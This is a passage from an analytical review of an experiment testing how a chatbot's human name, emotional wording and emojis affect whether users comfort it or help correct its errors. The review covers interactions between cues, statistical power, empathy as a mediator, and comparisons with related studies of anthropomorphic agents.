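The typical person's score barely changed, but the effect is still medium-sized by the usual labels because most scores were bunched near the bottom. When people differ little from one another, a small shift gives a large d.

The shift is easier to see among the kinder people. If the logarithms roughly followed a bell curve, about a third of the people who saw emojis averaged 4 or more, the level at which raters began to see some support in a message, compared with about one in seven of those who saw no emojis. These are estimates from rounded averages, and the curve fits imperfectly because scores cannot go below 1. But they suggest that emojis may have doubled the share of people who were fairly comforting, without changing how most people responded.

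### Attitudes to AI mattered too

People's general attitude to AI, measured before they met the chatbot, accounted for 7.7% of the variation in willingness to give practical help (F = 20.53). This is nearly five times the share for emotional expression, the strongest cue. Li and colleagues do not state the direction of this relationship, but presumably people who liked AI were more willing to help.

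These differences need testing too. The test statistic for the difference between attitude and emotional expression is (4.53 − 2.10)/√2, or about 1.7, just short of significance. Attitude had a clearly larger effect than human identity or emojis, with test statistics of 2.2 and 2.7. So the user's attitude probably mattered more for practical help than the chatbot's design.

The link between liking AI and helping may not be causal. Nobody assigned people to like or dislike AI, so something else about them, such as a general tendency to be agreeable, could explain it. The share of variation each factor explains also depends on how much that factor varied, and attitudes ranged widely while each cue had only two settings.

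Attitude to AI mattered much less for comforting, where it accounted for only about 1% of the variation and was not significant (p = .079). This may be because liking AI makes people want it to work well, which is a reason to correct its labels but not to console it. Another possible reason is that attitude and willingness to help were both measured with agree-or-disagree questions, so people who tend to agree with such statements would score higher on both. Two of the five attitude statements were negative (one called AI dangerous), which should cancel some of that tendency but perhaps not all of it.

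Gender predicted comforting about as well as the human name and picture did (η² = .026 versus .024), though Li and colleagues do not say whether women or men were kinder. Age and education had no detectable effect on either kind of help.

### What the abstract leaves out

Li and colleagues write in their abstract that human identity and emotional expression increased both prosocial behaviour and intention. They do not mention emojis there, although emojis had the largest estimated effect on what people did during the conversation. Someone who read only the abstract would also wrongly conclude that a human name had been shown to increase willingness to give practical help.

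The likely reason for the omission is that the paper is mainly about empathy, which emojis did not measurably increase. The results section reports the findings for all three cues clearly. The claim about human identity and practical help is harder to defend. Li and colleagues repeat it in the introduction, although the direct comparison was not significant (p = .158). They base it on a separate analysis, in which the name and picture increased affective empathy and people who felt more of it were more willing to help. This suggests a possible way for the name to affect helping, but it is weaker evidence than a direct finding that people who met Jamie were more willing to help than people who met AI-Bot-002.

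The distinction matters in practice because Li and colleagues advise designers who want users to help with a task to give the chatbot a human name and photo, and to have it sound nervous or sorry when it makes mistakes. The advice about sounding sorry is based on a result that only just reached significance. The estimated gain from the name is a quarter of a point on a question about what people would be willing to do.

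## Do the cues work independently or together?

The advice to designers from Li and colleagues pairs a human name with an apologetic tone. In their discussion they go further, writing that the effect of several cues together "exceeds the sum of individual features" and that there may be a "tipping point" beyond which human-like design has rapidly growing influence. A main effect cannot test these claims, because it averages over all the versions of a chatbot. The test needs the average for each of the eight versions:

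| Human-like cues | Comforting (log scale) | Comforting (converted to 1–9) | Willingness to give practical help (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .24 | 1.74 | 3.70 |
| Human identity | .38 | 2.40 | 3.68 |
| Emotional expression | .37 | 2.34 | 3.84 |
| Emojis | .40 | 2.51 | 3.83 |
| Identity and emotion | .43 | 2.69 | 4.45 |
| Identity and emojis | .39 | 2.45 | 3.83 |
| Emotion and emojis | .50 | 3.16 | 3.90 |
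| All three | .64 | 4.37 | 4.27 |

The converted scores are geometric means, and each row describes 30 or 31 people.

### More than the sum of the parts?

The chatbot with all three cues got the most comfort, significantly more than every other version except the robot-named chatbot with emotional wording and emojis. But it would also rank first if each cue worked independently, because three gains add up to more than one or two. To find out whether the cues strengthen each other, we have to compare the combined gain with the sum of the separate gains.

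Whether the three cues together add more than the sum of their separate gains depends on the scale. On the log scale, the human name and picture add .14 to the plainest chatbot's average, emotional wording adds .13 and emojis add .16, for a total of .43. All three cues together add .40, slightly less than that total. On the nine-point scale, the separate gains are 0.66, 0.60 and 0.77, or about 2.0 points in total, while all three cues together add about 2.6, nearly a third more.

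The two answers differ because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original scores. If the cues work independently on the log scale, each multiplies the score by a fixed factor, here about 1.4, so all three together would raise the typical score from 1.74 to about 4.7. If they work independently on the nine-point scale, each adds a fixed number of points, and all three would raise it to about 3.8. The actual score with all three cues was 4.37, between the two predictions.

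There is no good reason to prefer either scale. Li and colleagues took logarithms to meet a requirement of their statistical test, not because they had a theory that kindness multiplies. The nine points may not be equal steps either, since nobody knows whether moving from no support to a hint of sympathy is as big a change as moving from sympathy to full recognition of someone's feelings. So whether the combined effect "exceeds the sum" depends on the choice of scale, which has little to do with chatbots.

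Chance could also explain both gaps. The shortfall of .03 on the log scale has a standard error of about .11, and the excess of 0.6 points on the nine-point scale has a standard error of about 0.7.

If a cue increases comforting in one setting and reduces it in another, the interaction survives any change of scale, because stretching or squeezing the scale can alter the size of the two effects but not their direction. The comforting scores show no such reversal beyond a drop of .01 when the emoji-only chatbot also gets a human name.

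### Is there a tipping point?

Comforting rises with the first human-like cue, rises less with the second and rises more again with the third. Chatbots with no cues averaged .24, those with one .38, those with two .44 and the one with all three .64, so the first cue adds .14, the second .06 and the third .20. Li and colleagues had not predicted this pattern. If there were a tipping point, the first cues would make little difference and a later one would make a lot. The third step is larger than the second by about two standard errors, which is borderline, but it is larger than the first by less than one.

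*Effects of 'Humanizing' Chatbots* (Schanke et al., 2020), a field experiment on customer-service chatbots, also compared different numbers of cues. Its supplement estimates that one, two and three human-like features raised conversion, the share of customers who completed a transaction, by 7.6, 6.0 and 10.9 percentage points respectively. Three features again had the largest effect, but the 3.3-point gap between one feature and three is smaller than the standard error of the three-feature estimate (4.9 points). Completing a transaction is also very different from comforting.

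The best evidence that the full combination is special comes from the reasons people gave. Nine people who met the chatbot with all three cues said they comforted it because it felt like a real human being, and nobody in the other seven groups gave that reason. Yet this group rated its chatbot 4.25 on average for perceived anthropomorphism, below the 4.49 for the robot-named chatbot with emotional wording and emojis. Both results are possible if the full combination strongly affected a minority and did not affect the rest. But nine similar comments are weak evidence for a threshold.

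The ratings of perceived anthropomorphism show diminishing returns. On their own, emotional wording raised them by 1.66 points, the name and picture by 0.99 and emojis by 0.69. These effects add up to 3.34, but all three cues together raised the ratings by only 2.27. This shortfall is about 1.7 standard errors, so it is also uncertain, but it is the opposite of what a tipping point would produce.

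Li and colleagues base the tipping point partly on a three-way interaction in comforting that narrowly missed significance (F = 3.68, p = .056, η² = .013). In the table, emojis added .16 to the plain robot-named chatbot, .13 to the robot-named chatbot with emotional wording and .21 to Jamie with emotional wording, but only .01 to Jamie with factual wording. So the interaction arises largely because Jamie with factual wording and emojis did worse than the other chatbots would lead us to expect. Perhaps a crying face looks odd when someone with a human name is calmly listing the causes of a fault. Or the 30 people who met that chatbot may have been less forthcoming by chance.

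A chance result like this would not be surprising. Li and colleagues ran 16 interaction tests, four for each of four outcomes (comforting, practical help and the two kinds of empathy). If no interaction existed and the tests were independent, there would be about a 60% chance of at least one p-value of .056 or lower. The outcomes overlap, so the true figure is somewhat lower. For the four tests on comforting alone, the chance is about 20%.

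### A name and an apology

The other hint of an interaction, in willingness to give practical help, is easier to interpret. When the chatbot was called Jamie, emotional wording raised willingness to help by about 0.6 points, from 3.76 to 4.36. When it was called AI-Bot-002, the same wording raised it by only 0.1, from 3.77 to 3.87. The name alone made almost no difference (3.68, against 3.70 for the plainest chatbot).

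If this pattern is real, the main effect of emotional expression on practical help is misleading, because the average gain of 0.35 points would combine a large effect for chatbots with human names and almost none for the others. The pattern would also support the advice to designers better than the main effects do, because the name and the apology would work only together.

However, the interaction is not significant (F = 2.91, p = .089). The gap between the two effects is 0.5 points, and the data are compatible with anything from slightly below zero to about 1.1. The comforting scores don't show the same pattern, since emotional wording raised Jamie's average by .15 and the robot's by .12, almost the same amount (p = .657). If the name does matter for corrections, one would have to explain why an apology needs a human name to get people to correct a label but not to get them to offer comfort.

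Jamie with emotional wording and no emojis averaged 4.45 out of 5 for willingness to give practical help, and the answers in that group were unusually close together, presumably because many people had already chosen the top option. Such a ceiling hides further gains, so the true interaction could be larger than the estimate. It may also explain why adding emojis to this chatbot did not increase willingness. The average was slightly lower with emojis (4.27), so the chatbot with all three cues did not score highest for practical help.

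### Why 30 people per version is too few

An interaction is a difference between two differences, which makes it hard to measure. The main effect of emotional wording compares the 123 people whose chatbot used it with the 121 whose chatbot did not. Testing whether the name changes that effect means estimating it among the people whose chatbot was called Jamie (about 61 with emotional wording and 61 without), estimating it again among those whose chatbot was called AI-Bot-002, and subtracting one estimate from the other.

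Each of those estimates uses half of the participants, which multiplies its standard error by √2. Subtracting one estimate from the other multiplies the error by √2 again. The standard error of the interaction is therefore twice that of the main effect, 0.26 standard deviations instead of 0.13. For a three-way interaction, it doubles again to 0.51.

With 244 people, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of 0.36 standard deviations, a two-way interaction of 0.72 or a three-way interaction of 1.4. Each of these is about 2.8 standard errors. The largest main effect on helping was 0.58, for emojis on comforting. The experiment could therefore reliably detect an interaction between two cues only if one changed the other's effect by more than any cue's average effect on helping.

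Detecting a two-way interaction of 0.36 standard deviations as reliably as a main effect of that size takes four times as many people, or about 970. Detecting an interaction half as large takes 16 times as many people as that main effect, or about 3,900.

The same problem affects the question of which cues work alone. Compared with the plainest chatbot, each single cue raised comforting by 2.1 to 2.6 standard errors, which would usually be enough for significance. But eight groups can be paired in 28 ways, so Li and colleagues used a test that guards against false positives across all 28 comparisons. Under that test, a gap had to be roughly .19 on the log scale to be significant, and the single cues produced gaps of .13 to .16. Each cue probably increases comforting by itself, and by about the same amount, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for the main effects.

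Medical statisticians have long argued about this weakness, because they use the same design to test several treatments in one trial. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a historical review, quotes one critic who called the factorial experiment "rather a poor experiment" because it has little power to detect the effect of a treatment given alone. The review defends the design and attributes such problems to a mismatch between the question and the comparison. By the same reasoning, Li and colleagues' main effects are a good guide to whether a human name helps on average across these eight chatbots, but a poor guide to whether it would help a particular one.

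Some researchers now recruit far more people. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, varied a chatbot's picture, name and communication style in every combination in an experiment on financial advice with 1,256 participants. With a sample that size, researchers can reliably detect an interaction of 0.32 standard deviations between two cues, but an interaction among all three would have to be about 0.63 to be detected as reliably.

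Reani and colleagues built their theory around how human the chatbot seemed to each person rather than around particular cues. They argue that designers rarely copy the exact mix of cues from an experiment, so a result about perceived human-likeness is more useful to them than a result about a specific mix. This would avoid the problem of interactions between cues if every cue worked by making the chatbot seem more human. But emojis increased comforting about as much as emotional wording did, while increasing perceived human-likeness much less, so the particular cue matters, at least for helping.

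### Cues that need company

Other experiments have found interactions, though mostly in how people perceive a chatbot and not in whether they help it. Seeger and colleagues found that non-verbal cues reduce perceived anthropomorphism on their own but increase it alongside verbal or identity cues. Because the effect changes direction, no change of scale can remove this interaction.

Li and colleagues' data show something close to the opposite pattern. Emojis raised the rating even when they were the only human-like cue. Averaged across both kinds of wording, they raised it by 0.77 points when the chatbot had a robot name and by only 0.15 when it had a human one. According to Seeger and colleagues, a human identity should have made the emojis more effective. Wording made almost no difference to the emojis' effect, which was 0.45 points for factual chatbots and 0.47 for emotional ones. The gap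 between 0.77 and 0.15 is about two standard errors, so it is only borderline evidence of an interaction, but it makes it harder to claim as a general rule that emojis work only alongside other human-like cues.

Human names may also depend on other cues. Tsai and Chuan (2024), in *How Effective Are Anthropomorphic Chatbots?*, built chatbots for the drinks brand Red Bull in Taiwan, some with a human name and face and some without. Half of the chatbots also chatted sociably, asking how the person's day was going, sending funny memes to anyone having a bad day, and joking about needing a Red Bull when they failed to understand a message. Tsai and Chuan concluded that a human name and face make a chatbot seem warmer only if it also has many of these conversational cues, and that designers should not use names and faces by default. Similarly, there was a hint in Li and colleagues' data that Jamie's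 name encouraged practical help only when Jamie also sounded sorry. But Tsai and Chuan's sociable chatbots differed from the others in so many ways that it is unclear which cues the human name depended on.

An experiment with animal chatbots suggests why emojis can backfire. In *Wild Narratives*, Li, Patwari and Lee (2024) had 240 people talk to a chatbot that told the story of a horse learning to carry a rider. They varied the same three kinds of cue, adapted to a horse, with 30 people per version. The chatbot either described its feelings ("I felt a sharp, searing pain on my back") or did not, and used either horse-face emojis or none. It was called either "Strider", shown with a photograph of a horse, or "Horse Bot", shown with a picture of a robot.

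Emotional wording was the most effective cue. It raised affective empathy from 3.20 to 3.63 on a five-point scale (η² = .038) and cognitive empathy from 3.92 to 4.12 (η² = .019). It also raised people's willingness to sign a petition about riding equipment from 3.66 to 3.93 (η² = .017). The petition would benefit horses and not the chatbot, yet emotional wording explained about as much of the variation in willingness to sign it as in practical help for the image-labelling chatbot (η² = .016). The name and picture had no detectable effect on any of these outcomes. Inattention cannot explain why the name did so little, because 98.8% of participants correctly picked it out afterwards.

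Emojis lowered cognitive empathy from 4.13 to 3.92 (η² = .026). One participant said that the chatbot spoke in a matter-of-fact way and that its emojis "felt like someone else put them there." This fits Seeger and colleagues' finding, since emojis could look artificial in plain text but natural beside emotional text. But 17 participants thought the emojis made the chatbot more human, against 13 who found them artificial. Li, Patwari and Lee report only the average effect of emojis on empathy, so we don't know whether the factual chatbots caused the drop. With 30 people per version, the study was probably too small to tell.

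### Cues that stand in for one another

Cues can also replace each other, so that a chatbot with one gains little from a second. Go and Sundar (2019), in *Humanizing chatbots*, call this compensation. Their 141 participants imagined buying a digital camera as a birthday present and asked for advice in an online shop's live chat. The researchers tested every combination of three features, which Penn State's *Adding human touch to unchatty chatbots may lead to bigger letdown* describes in more detail. The chat window labelled the agent as either a chatbot or a person and showed either a human-like avatar or a plain speech bubble. The agent was also either more or less interactive, differing only in that the more interactive version repeated part of what the customer had just said. A human operator was in fact behind every conversation.

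Go and Sundar found that a more interactive conversation made up for the lack of a human-like appearance. According to the university's account, a human-like avatar also raised people's expectations, so an unresponsive conversation disappointed them more than it did when the chatbot had no such avatar.

Li and colleagues' ratings of perceived anthropomorphism also look like compensation. The name and picture raised them by 0.75 points when the wording was factual but by only 0.15 when it was emotional. A human name may add little once a chatbot has said it feels terrible. Both results need caution. Go and Sundar had 141 people in eight groups, or about 18 per version, so they could reliably detect only interactions of at least 0.94 standard deviations. A significant interaction in so small a sample is likely to be an overestimate.

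In the largest relevant experiment, two sets of cues added to how human-like a chatbot seemed, and neither set depended on the other or compensated for its absence. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 2,400 people in six countries talk freely with GPT-4o, a more fluent model than the one behind Jamie. They gave the chatbot one set of features, the other, both or neither. The design set included a human name, a human emoji as the profile picture, informal language with emojis, and replies of varying speed and length. The sociability set included warmth, empathy and follow-up questions. On a five-point scale from machine-like to human-like, the design features alone raised the rating by 0.204 and sociability alone raised it by 0.181. Together they raised it by 0.386, almost exactly the sum of the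 separate gains (0.385).

The effects of the two sets of features were close to additive, but the estimate is imprecise even with 2,400 people. The standard error of the interaction is about 0.1, so the data are compatible with a true interaction of nearly 0.2 in either direction, which is as large as the effect of either set alone. Results also differed between countries. The full combination clearly raised the rating in Brazil, Germany and the United States but had no significant effect in Egypt, India or Japan, and in some countries a single set of features had an effect near zero or below it. Because a human name and emojis belonged to the same set, the experiment cannot show whether those two cues depend on each other.

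### Why packages of cues cannot answer the question

That last problem is worse in experiments that change several cues at once. In *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* (Huo, Li and Lin, 2026), 536 people in China watched one of two videos in which an AI presenter gave advice about sleep. One presenter was a stylised 3D figure who stood still and went straight into the disclaimer and the facts. The other looked almost like a real woman, gestured with her hands, greeted viewers and addressed them directly, and her video was 28 seconds longer.

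Viewers found the second presenter much more human-like (5.24 against 3.79 on a seven-point scale, d = 1.87) and felt more strongly that they were in the presence of a social being. The design cannot show which feature was responsible. The greeting may have produced the whole difference, or the realistic face may have raised the ratings while the gestures lowered them. The extra 28 seconds may also have helped. Huo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for factorial experiments that hold the content and length of the videos constant.

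If Li and colleagues had used a package design, comparing only the plainest chatbot with the one that had all three cues, they would have found a very large effect on comforting, about 1.7 standard deviations, with just 60 people. But they would not have learned that each cue had its own effect, that a human name had no effect on practical help without emotional wording, or that the chatbot with a robot name, emotional wording and emojis came a reasonably close second.

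Package experiments suit a company choosing between two finished designs, since it only needs to know which works better. They are also an inexpensive way to find out whether human-like design matters at all. But a company that wants to drop one feature, perhaps because it makes the chatbot seem manipulative, needs an experiment that varies the features separately to estimate what the rest would do without it.

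## Does empathy explain why people help?

Varying the cues one at a time showed that each made people more comforting, but not why. Li and colleagues expected empathy to be the link, which statisticians call a mediator. In their account, a cue helps people understand the chatbot's situation or feel more for it, and this leads them to help it more.

This invented example shows how researchers estimate mediation. Suppose sad wording raises sympathy for a chatbot by 1.5 points, and among people who met the same version, each extra point of sympathy goes with 0.2 more points of comfort. The indirect effect, which is the part that runs through sympathy, is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 points. If sad wording raises comfort by 0.5 points in total, the remaining 0.2 is the direct effect, which includes all the ways wording affects comfort other than through sympathy.

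The two numbers in that multiplication rest on different kinds of evidence. People were randomly assigned to meet the sad chatbot, so an experiment can show that its wording caused the extra sympathy. The link between sympathy and comfort is only a correlation, because how much sympathy people felt was not randomly assigned. Sympathetic people may differ from others in ways that would make them kinder anyway.

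### How the cues affected empathy

After the chat, people rated six feelings, such as compassion, from 1 to 7 as a measure of affective empathy. For cognitive empathy, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with three statements about the chatbot's difficulties.

| Kind of empathy | Cue | Average without the cue | Average with the cue | p | η² | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affective (1–7) | Emotional expression | 3.26 | 4.77 | <.001 | .154 | 0.90 |
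| Affective (1–7) | Human identity | 3.71 | 4.34 | .004 | .027 | 0.38 |
| Affective (1–7) | Emojis | 3.90 | 4.15 | .078 | .010 | 0.23 |
| Cognitive (1–5) | Emotional expression | 2.96 | 3.58 | <.001 | .072 | 0.57 |
| Cognitive (1–5) | Human identity | 3.15 | 3.39 | .042 | .015 | 0.26 |
| Cognitive (1–5) | Emojis | 3.24 | 3.30 | .453 | .002 | 0.10 |

The d values and the averages for emojis follow from other figures in the paper.

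Emotional wording had a larger effect on affective empathy than any cue had on helping. Its effect on affective empathy was also clearly larger than that of the name and picture, with a test statistic of about 2.9 for the difference. For cognitive empathy, the same comparison gives 1.7, which is at most suggestive evidence of a difference.

Emojis had no significant effect on either kind of empathy, but the effect on affective empathy was close to significant, and we cannot say that emojis did less than the name and picture (the test statistic for the difference is 0.8). Most of the gain came from the plainest chatbot, whose average rose from 2.52 to 3.22 with emojis. The other three gained between 0 and 0.21.

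None of Li and colleagues' eight interaction tests on empathy came near significance, so their results don't support their warning to designers that adding more cues can produce non-linear increases in affective empathy.

### From empathy to help

Li and colleagues then fitted a single model containing every path from a cue, through empathy, to helping. The table shows their estimates, with an asterisk where p was below .05.

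| Cue | Kind of help | Through affective empathy | Through cognitive empathy | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human identity | Comforting | .18* | .11 | .21 |
| Human identity | Practical help | .12* | .06 | .07 |
| Emotional expression | Comforting | .40* | .27* | .03 |
| Emotional expression | Practical help | .26* | .13* | −.06 |
| Emojis | Comforting | .06 | .02 | .87* |
| Emojis | Practical help | .04 | .01 | −.01 |

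These numbers appear to be points on the original scales. For example, the three routes from emotional expression to practical help add up to 0.33, close to the 0.35 difference between the plain averages. If so, emotional wording raised comforting by about 0.7 points out of nine, nearly all of it through empathy, while emojis raised it by about 0.95 points, less than a tenth of it through empathy.

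Emotional wording raised affective empathy by 1.5 points, so each extra point of empathy went with about 0.27 points more comforting (.40 ÷ 1.5). If nothing else differed, someone who felt all six emotions "extremely" would be only about 1.6 points more comforting than someone who felt none of them.

Li and colleagues conclude that affective empathy "fully" mediated the effect of the name and picture on both kinds of help. The estimates for comforting do not support this. The direct effect was not significant, but it was larger than the indirect effect through affective empathy (.21 versus .18) and could plausibly be anywhere from −.10 to .53. The estimates also do not support the claim that the name worked through affective and not cognitive empathy, because the difference between the two indirect effects (.18 and .11) could easily be due to chance.

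The result for practical help is stranger, because the name had a significant indirect effect through empathy but no detectable effect overall. This can happen when the steps from name to empathy and from empathy to helping are each easier to detect than the overall effect, or when empathy does not actually cause the helping.

### Why emojis took another route

Emojis increased comforting without measurably increasing empathy, and Li and colleagues offer two explanations. One is automatic social habit, which they also use to explain the result for practical help. On this view, someone who sees a crying face types "don't worry" before feeling any empathy. The other is that emojis make the chatbot look sad, and people respond to that.

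The second explanation fits what ten people in the emoji-only group said, but it only works if people noticed the chatbot's sadness and responded to it without feeling much themselves, perhaps because ignoring it seemed rude. Emotional wording also made the chatbot look sad, and its effect on comforting came with much more empathy. If the emojis worked in the same way, they should have raised empathy too. One of the ten wanted to make the chatbot feel better but added, "I know it can't really feel emotions."

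Researchers could help separate the explanations by asking people how sad the chatbot seemed and by showing some people cheerful or neutral emojis. If people comforted the chatbot as much when it used a smiling face as when it used a crying one, its apparent sadness could not be the reason.

### Which came first?

The model places empathy before help, but Li and colleagues measured empathy after the chat in which people had given or withheld comfort. Someone who has just told a chatbot four times not to be sad may conclude that they must have felt sorry for it. The model fit the data well, but a model in which comforting produces empathy could fit about as well, so the fit doesn't show which came first.

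Helping a machine may change how people see it. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, had 129 people read about a housework robot that had broken down. In the story, the reader or a relative either repaired it or moved it to the next room. People who imagined repairing the robot themselves thought it more capable of feeling pleasure than people who imagined moving it (p = .004), and were more reluctant to throw it away. When the relative acted, repairing the robot rather than moving it made no difference to either judgment.

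Tanibe and colleagues explain this by a mental template in which a good deed needs someone who benefits, so people who see themselves doing one assume the recipient has feelings. The experiment measured beliefs about a robot's mind, not empathy, and the helping was imagined. On a broader measure of the robot's capacity for feeling, the difference was only marginally significant (p = .087). Still, the same process could have occurred in the chats with Jamie, where comforting Jamie could have led people to take the sadness more seriously.

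It is also unclear whether empathy comes before willingness to give practical help. People reported both in the same survey, so a generous mood could have raised both answers. Their attitude to AI could also have affected both. It accounted for 5.3% of the variation in affective empathy, about twice as much as the name and picture did, and it also predicted willingness to help. Li and colleagues adjusted for attitude when comparing the cues, but do not mention doing so in the mediation model.

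Another problem is that one of the three statements used to measure cognitive empathy is "I believe the agent's unsatisfactory performance came from the poor working conditions." An engineer who thinks that dust damages computers could agree strongly without taking the chatbot's point of view. Someone who believes the excuse may also be more willing to correct a label, because the chatbot then seems unlucky rather than incompetent. So part of the effect attributed to cognitive empathy may come from believing the excuse.

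### What people said about their reasons

Li and colleagues also asked people in the survey why they had or had not comforted the chatbot, and why they would or would not help it. Of the 122 people who met Jamie, 35 said they were inclined to comfort the chatbot because they imagined themselves in its position. One explained, "I would like the same thing done for me." Of the 123 whose chatbot used emotional wording, 38 said its feelings had made them sympathetic. Empathy was the reason 28 people gave for being willing to offer practical help, and none of them were in the group whose chatbot had no human-like cues.

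These comments fit the idea that empathy matters, and they count against the claim that the name works only through affective empathy. More than a quarter of the people who met Jamie described imagining themselves in another's position, which is cognitive empathy. Li and colleagues suggest that these people may be unusually inclined to take others' perspectives. But the estimated effect through cognitive empathy was positive, and the experiment may have been too small to confirm it.

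Other people gave reasons that don't require empathy. For example, nine said the chatbot with all three cues felt like a real human being. Those who refused to comfort a chatbot mostly said it was a program without genuine feelings. One said, "If it was sad, it's because it was programmed to be sad." Many of those who refused had talked to chatbots with factual wording, but some had talked to emotional ones and were unmoved.

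In their conclusion, Li and colleagues name two different motives, wanting the collaboration to go well and being a helpful person in general. Neither is a theme in the results section, though some comments match them. One person who cited empathy added that they would be happier if the chatbot worked well.

People's explanations of their own behaviour are weak evidence about its causes, since people may give whatever reason sounds sensible. The survey also asked how compassionate and sympathetic participants had felt, which could have suggested an answer. The comments are more useful for showing that people had several motives than for measuring how much each one mattered.

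### Changing empathy directly

A stronger test would change how much empathy people feel and measure whether their helping changes too. Psychologists often try to do this by telling some participants to imagine how another person feels and other participants to stay detached. Li and colleagues varied the chatbot, not the instructions people received, so their experiment does not include this comparison.

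Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2023), in *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities*, ran the comparison with an imaginary AI. They gave 273 people an article about a software copy of a human brain that works in a factory under unpleasant conditions until its owners shut it down as obsolete. They asked some people to imagine how the worker felt, asked others to be objective, and gave the rest no instructions. Everyone then rated how much moral concern such beings deserve and how much empathy they felt, using the same six emotions as in the chatbot experiment.

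| Instruction | Empathy (1–7) | Moral concern (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine how it feels | 4.16 | 3.95 |
| None | 3.95 | 4.05 |
| Stay objective | 3.64 | 4.04 |

The instructions changed empathy but had no significant effect on moral concern (p = .908). In a mediation analysis, however, Ladak and colleagues found a significant indirect effect, in which imagining the worker's feelings raised empathy and empathy raised concern. They suggest that staying objective also raised concern, perhaps by letting people reason more carefully, and so cancelled out the gain from empathy.

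A simpler explanation is that soft-hearted people may just score high on both empathy and moral concern, which had a correlation of .61 across individuals. If so, the analysis will attribute to empathy an effect it does not have, and an opposite direct effect will appear that cancels it out. Ladak and colleagues themselves advise caution about reading this step as causal. Li and colleagues' analysis depends on the same step, so its indirect effects could be too large for the same reason. This applies most to the name and practical help, where there was also no detectable overall effect.

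The best evidence that perspective-taking increases generosity towards a machine comes from *Influence of perspective taking through robotic virtual agents on prosocial behavior* (2022). 128 people in Japan watched an animated video of two robots working in a meeting room. When one robot's battery died, the other shared its power by placing a hand on its shoulder. Half the participants saw this from the point of view of the robot that needed help, and half from the helper's. They then said how much of an imaginary 1,000 yen they would give to a robot, and how much to another participant.

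People who had seen the scene as the robot in need gave more to the robot (p = .029, d = 0.39). They also gave more to the human, and this effect was similar in size but not significant (p = .07, d = 0.32), so the effect may not have been specific to robots. It is also unclear whether empathy was responsible. The researchers did not measure it, and about as many people mentioned it in their comments after one video (four) as after the other (three). The video from the helper's view may have made people less generous, since four people mentioned worries such as robots taking jobs after seeing it, compared with one after the other video. Hang, Ono and Yamada (2024), in *Perspective-taking for promoting prosocial behaviors through robot-robot VR task*, later found more altruism towards a robot after a similar experience in virtual reality.

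Perspective-taking has not improved people's attitudes to robots. In *Diversity Training With Robots*, Wullenkord and Eyssel (2022) showed 55 people a picture of NAO, a small humanoid robot, and asked them to write about a day in its life. Some wrote from the robot's point of view, some tried to avoid stereotypes about robots, and some had no further instruction. Anxiety about robots was about the same in the group that took the robot's perspective (3.53 out of 7) as in the group with no further instruction (3.63). It was lower only in the group that tried to avoid stereotypes (2.71). Wullenkord and Eyssel conclude that perspective-taking backfired, but with 20 people or fewer in each group, the experiment shows at most that it had no large benefit.

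Ikeda (2024), in *Exploratory Investigation of the Effects of Perspective Taking and Awareness of Vulnerability*, used the same writing task with 360 people in four groups. One group wrote from NAO's point of view, one learned that the robot was fragile and that nobody could fully restore it after severe damage, one did both and one did neither. The groups did not differ detectably in their anxiety about robots, how much mind they attributed to them or how friendly the robot seemed. The warning about fragility is the manipulation closest to the chatbot's story of dust and overheating. But people wrote about a picture of a robot that never complained to them, and Ikeda did not measure whether they would help it.

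Researchers could test empathy in Li and colleagues' setting by keeping the chatbot identical, telling half of the people beforehand to imagine how it feels and the other half to stay objective, and then scoring the comfort that each group gives. The instructions would have to work much better than those in Ladak and colleagues' experiment, which changed empathy by only about half a point. If each point of empathy caused a quarter of a point more comfort, a change of that size would raise comforting by about 0.14 on the nine-point scale, and detecting this reliably would take several thousand people.

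## Does it matter whether people think they are dealing with a human?

Jamie's name and picture made people somewhat more comforting, but everyone knew that Jamie was software, and the researchers never put a real person in its place. Other experiments look at how people treat a partner they believe is human.

"Human identity" can mean three things, and experiments often mix them up. Li and colleagues varied a persona, which is a human name and picture on a chatbot that people know to be software. A human label is a statement, true or false, that the partner is a person. A human partner is an actual person who writes the replies or makes the decisions. Replacing a robot-named chatbot with a real colleague changes all three at once. In text, researchers can separate the label from the partner by presenting a person's messages as an AI's, or an AI's as a person's.

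### The gap between human and machine partners

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) combined 146 studies that compared human partners with machines doing the same job equally well. Across nine of these studies, people behaved less prosocially towards machines, by 0.65 standard deviations (95% interval 0.48 to 0.82). This means that a randomly chosen person with a human partner would behave more prosocially than a randomly chosen person with a machine partner about 68% of the time. Moral engagement, which includes feeling guilty about treating the partner badly, was 0.38 standard deviations lower with machines. The differences in trusting behaviour (0.02), stated trust (0.11) and self-disclosure (0.03) were small and not statistically significant.

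Prosocial behaviour here included adapting to a partner's perspective in a joint task and sharing money in dictator games, where one player decides how much of a sum to give to another, who has no say. Zhou and colleagues classed choices that depend on how the partner will react separately, as strategic economic behaviour, and the gap there was only 0.09. So people may treat machines much like humans when they have to consider the partner's reaction, but be less generous to machines than to humans when only the partner gains.

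The nine studies agreed fairly well, but Zhou and colleagues checked for publication bias only when an outcome had at least ten studies, so they did not check for it here. They included only peer-reviewed work and could have missed unpublished studies that found no gap. They searched in February 2024, and none of the studies that met their criteria used generative AI. The "human" was sometimes another participant, sometimes a member of the research team following a script, and sometimes an algorithm posing as a person. In all nine studies, people believed they were dealing with either a human or a machine, and in some the two also looked or sounded different.

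It is tempting to set the 0.65 beside the persona effect on comforting, a d of 0.34, and conclude that a name and picture close half of the gap. The calculation doesn't work, for several reasons:

- The outcomes differ. Sharing money costs the giver something, and typing a kind sentence costs almost nothing.
- Both figures are in standard deviations, but the standard deviations come from different measures, and comforting scores varied little.
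- All eight of Li and colleagues' chatbots were on the machine side of the gap. Nobody measured how much comfort a human would have received for the same excuses about dust and long hours, so we don't know how large the gap in comforting is, or whether there is one.

### Closeness and disclosure

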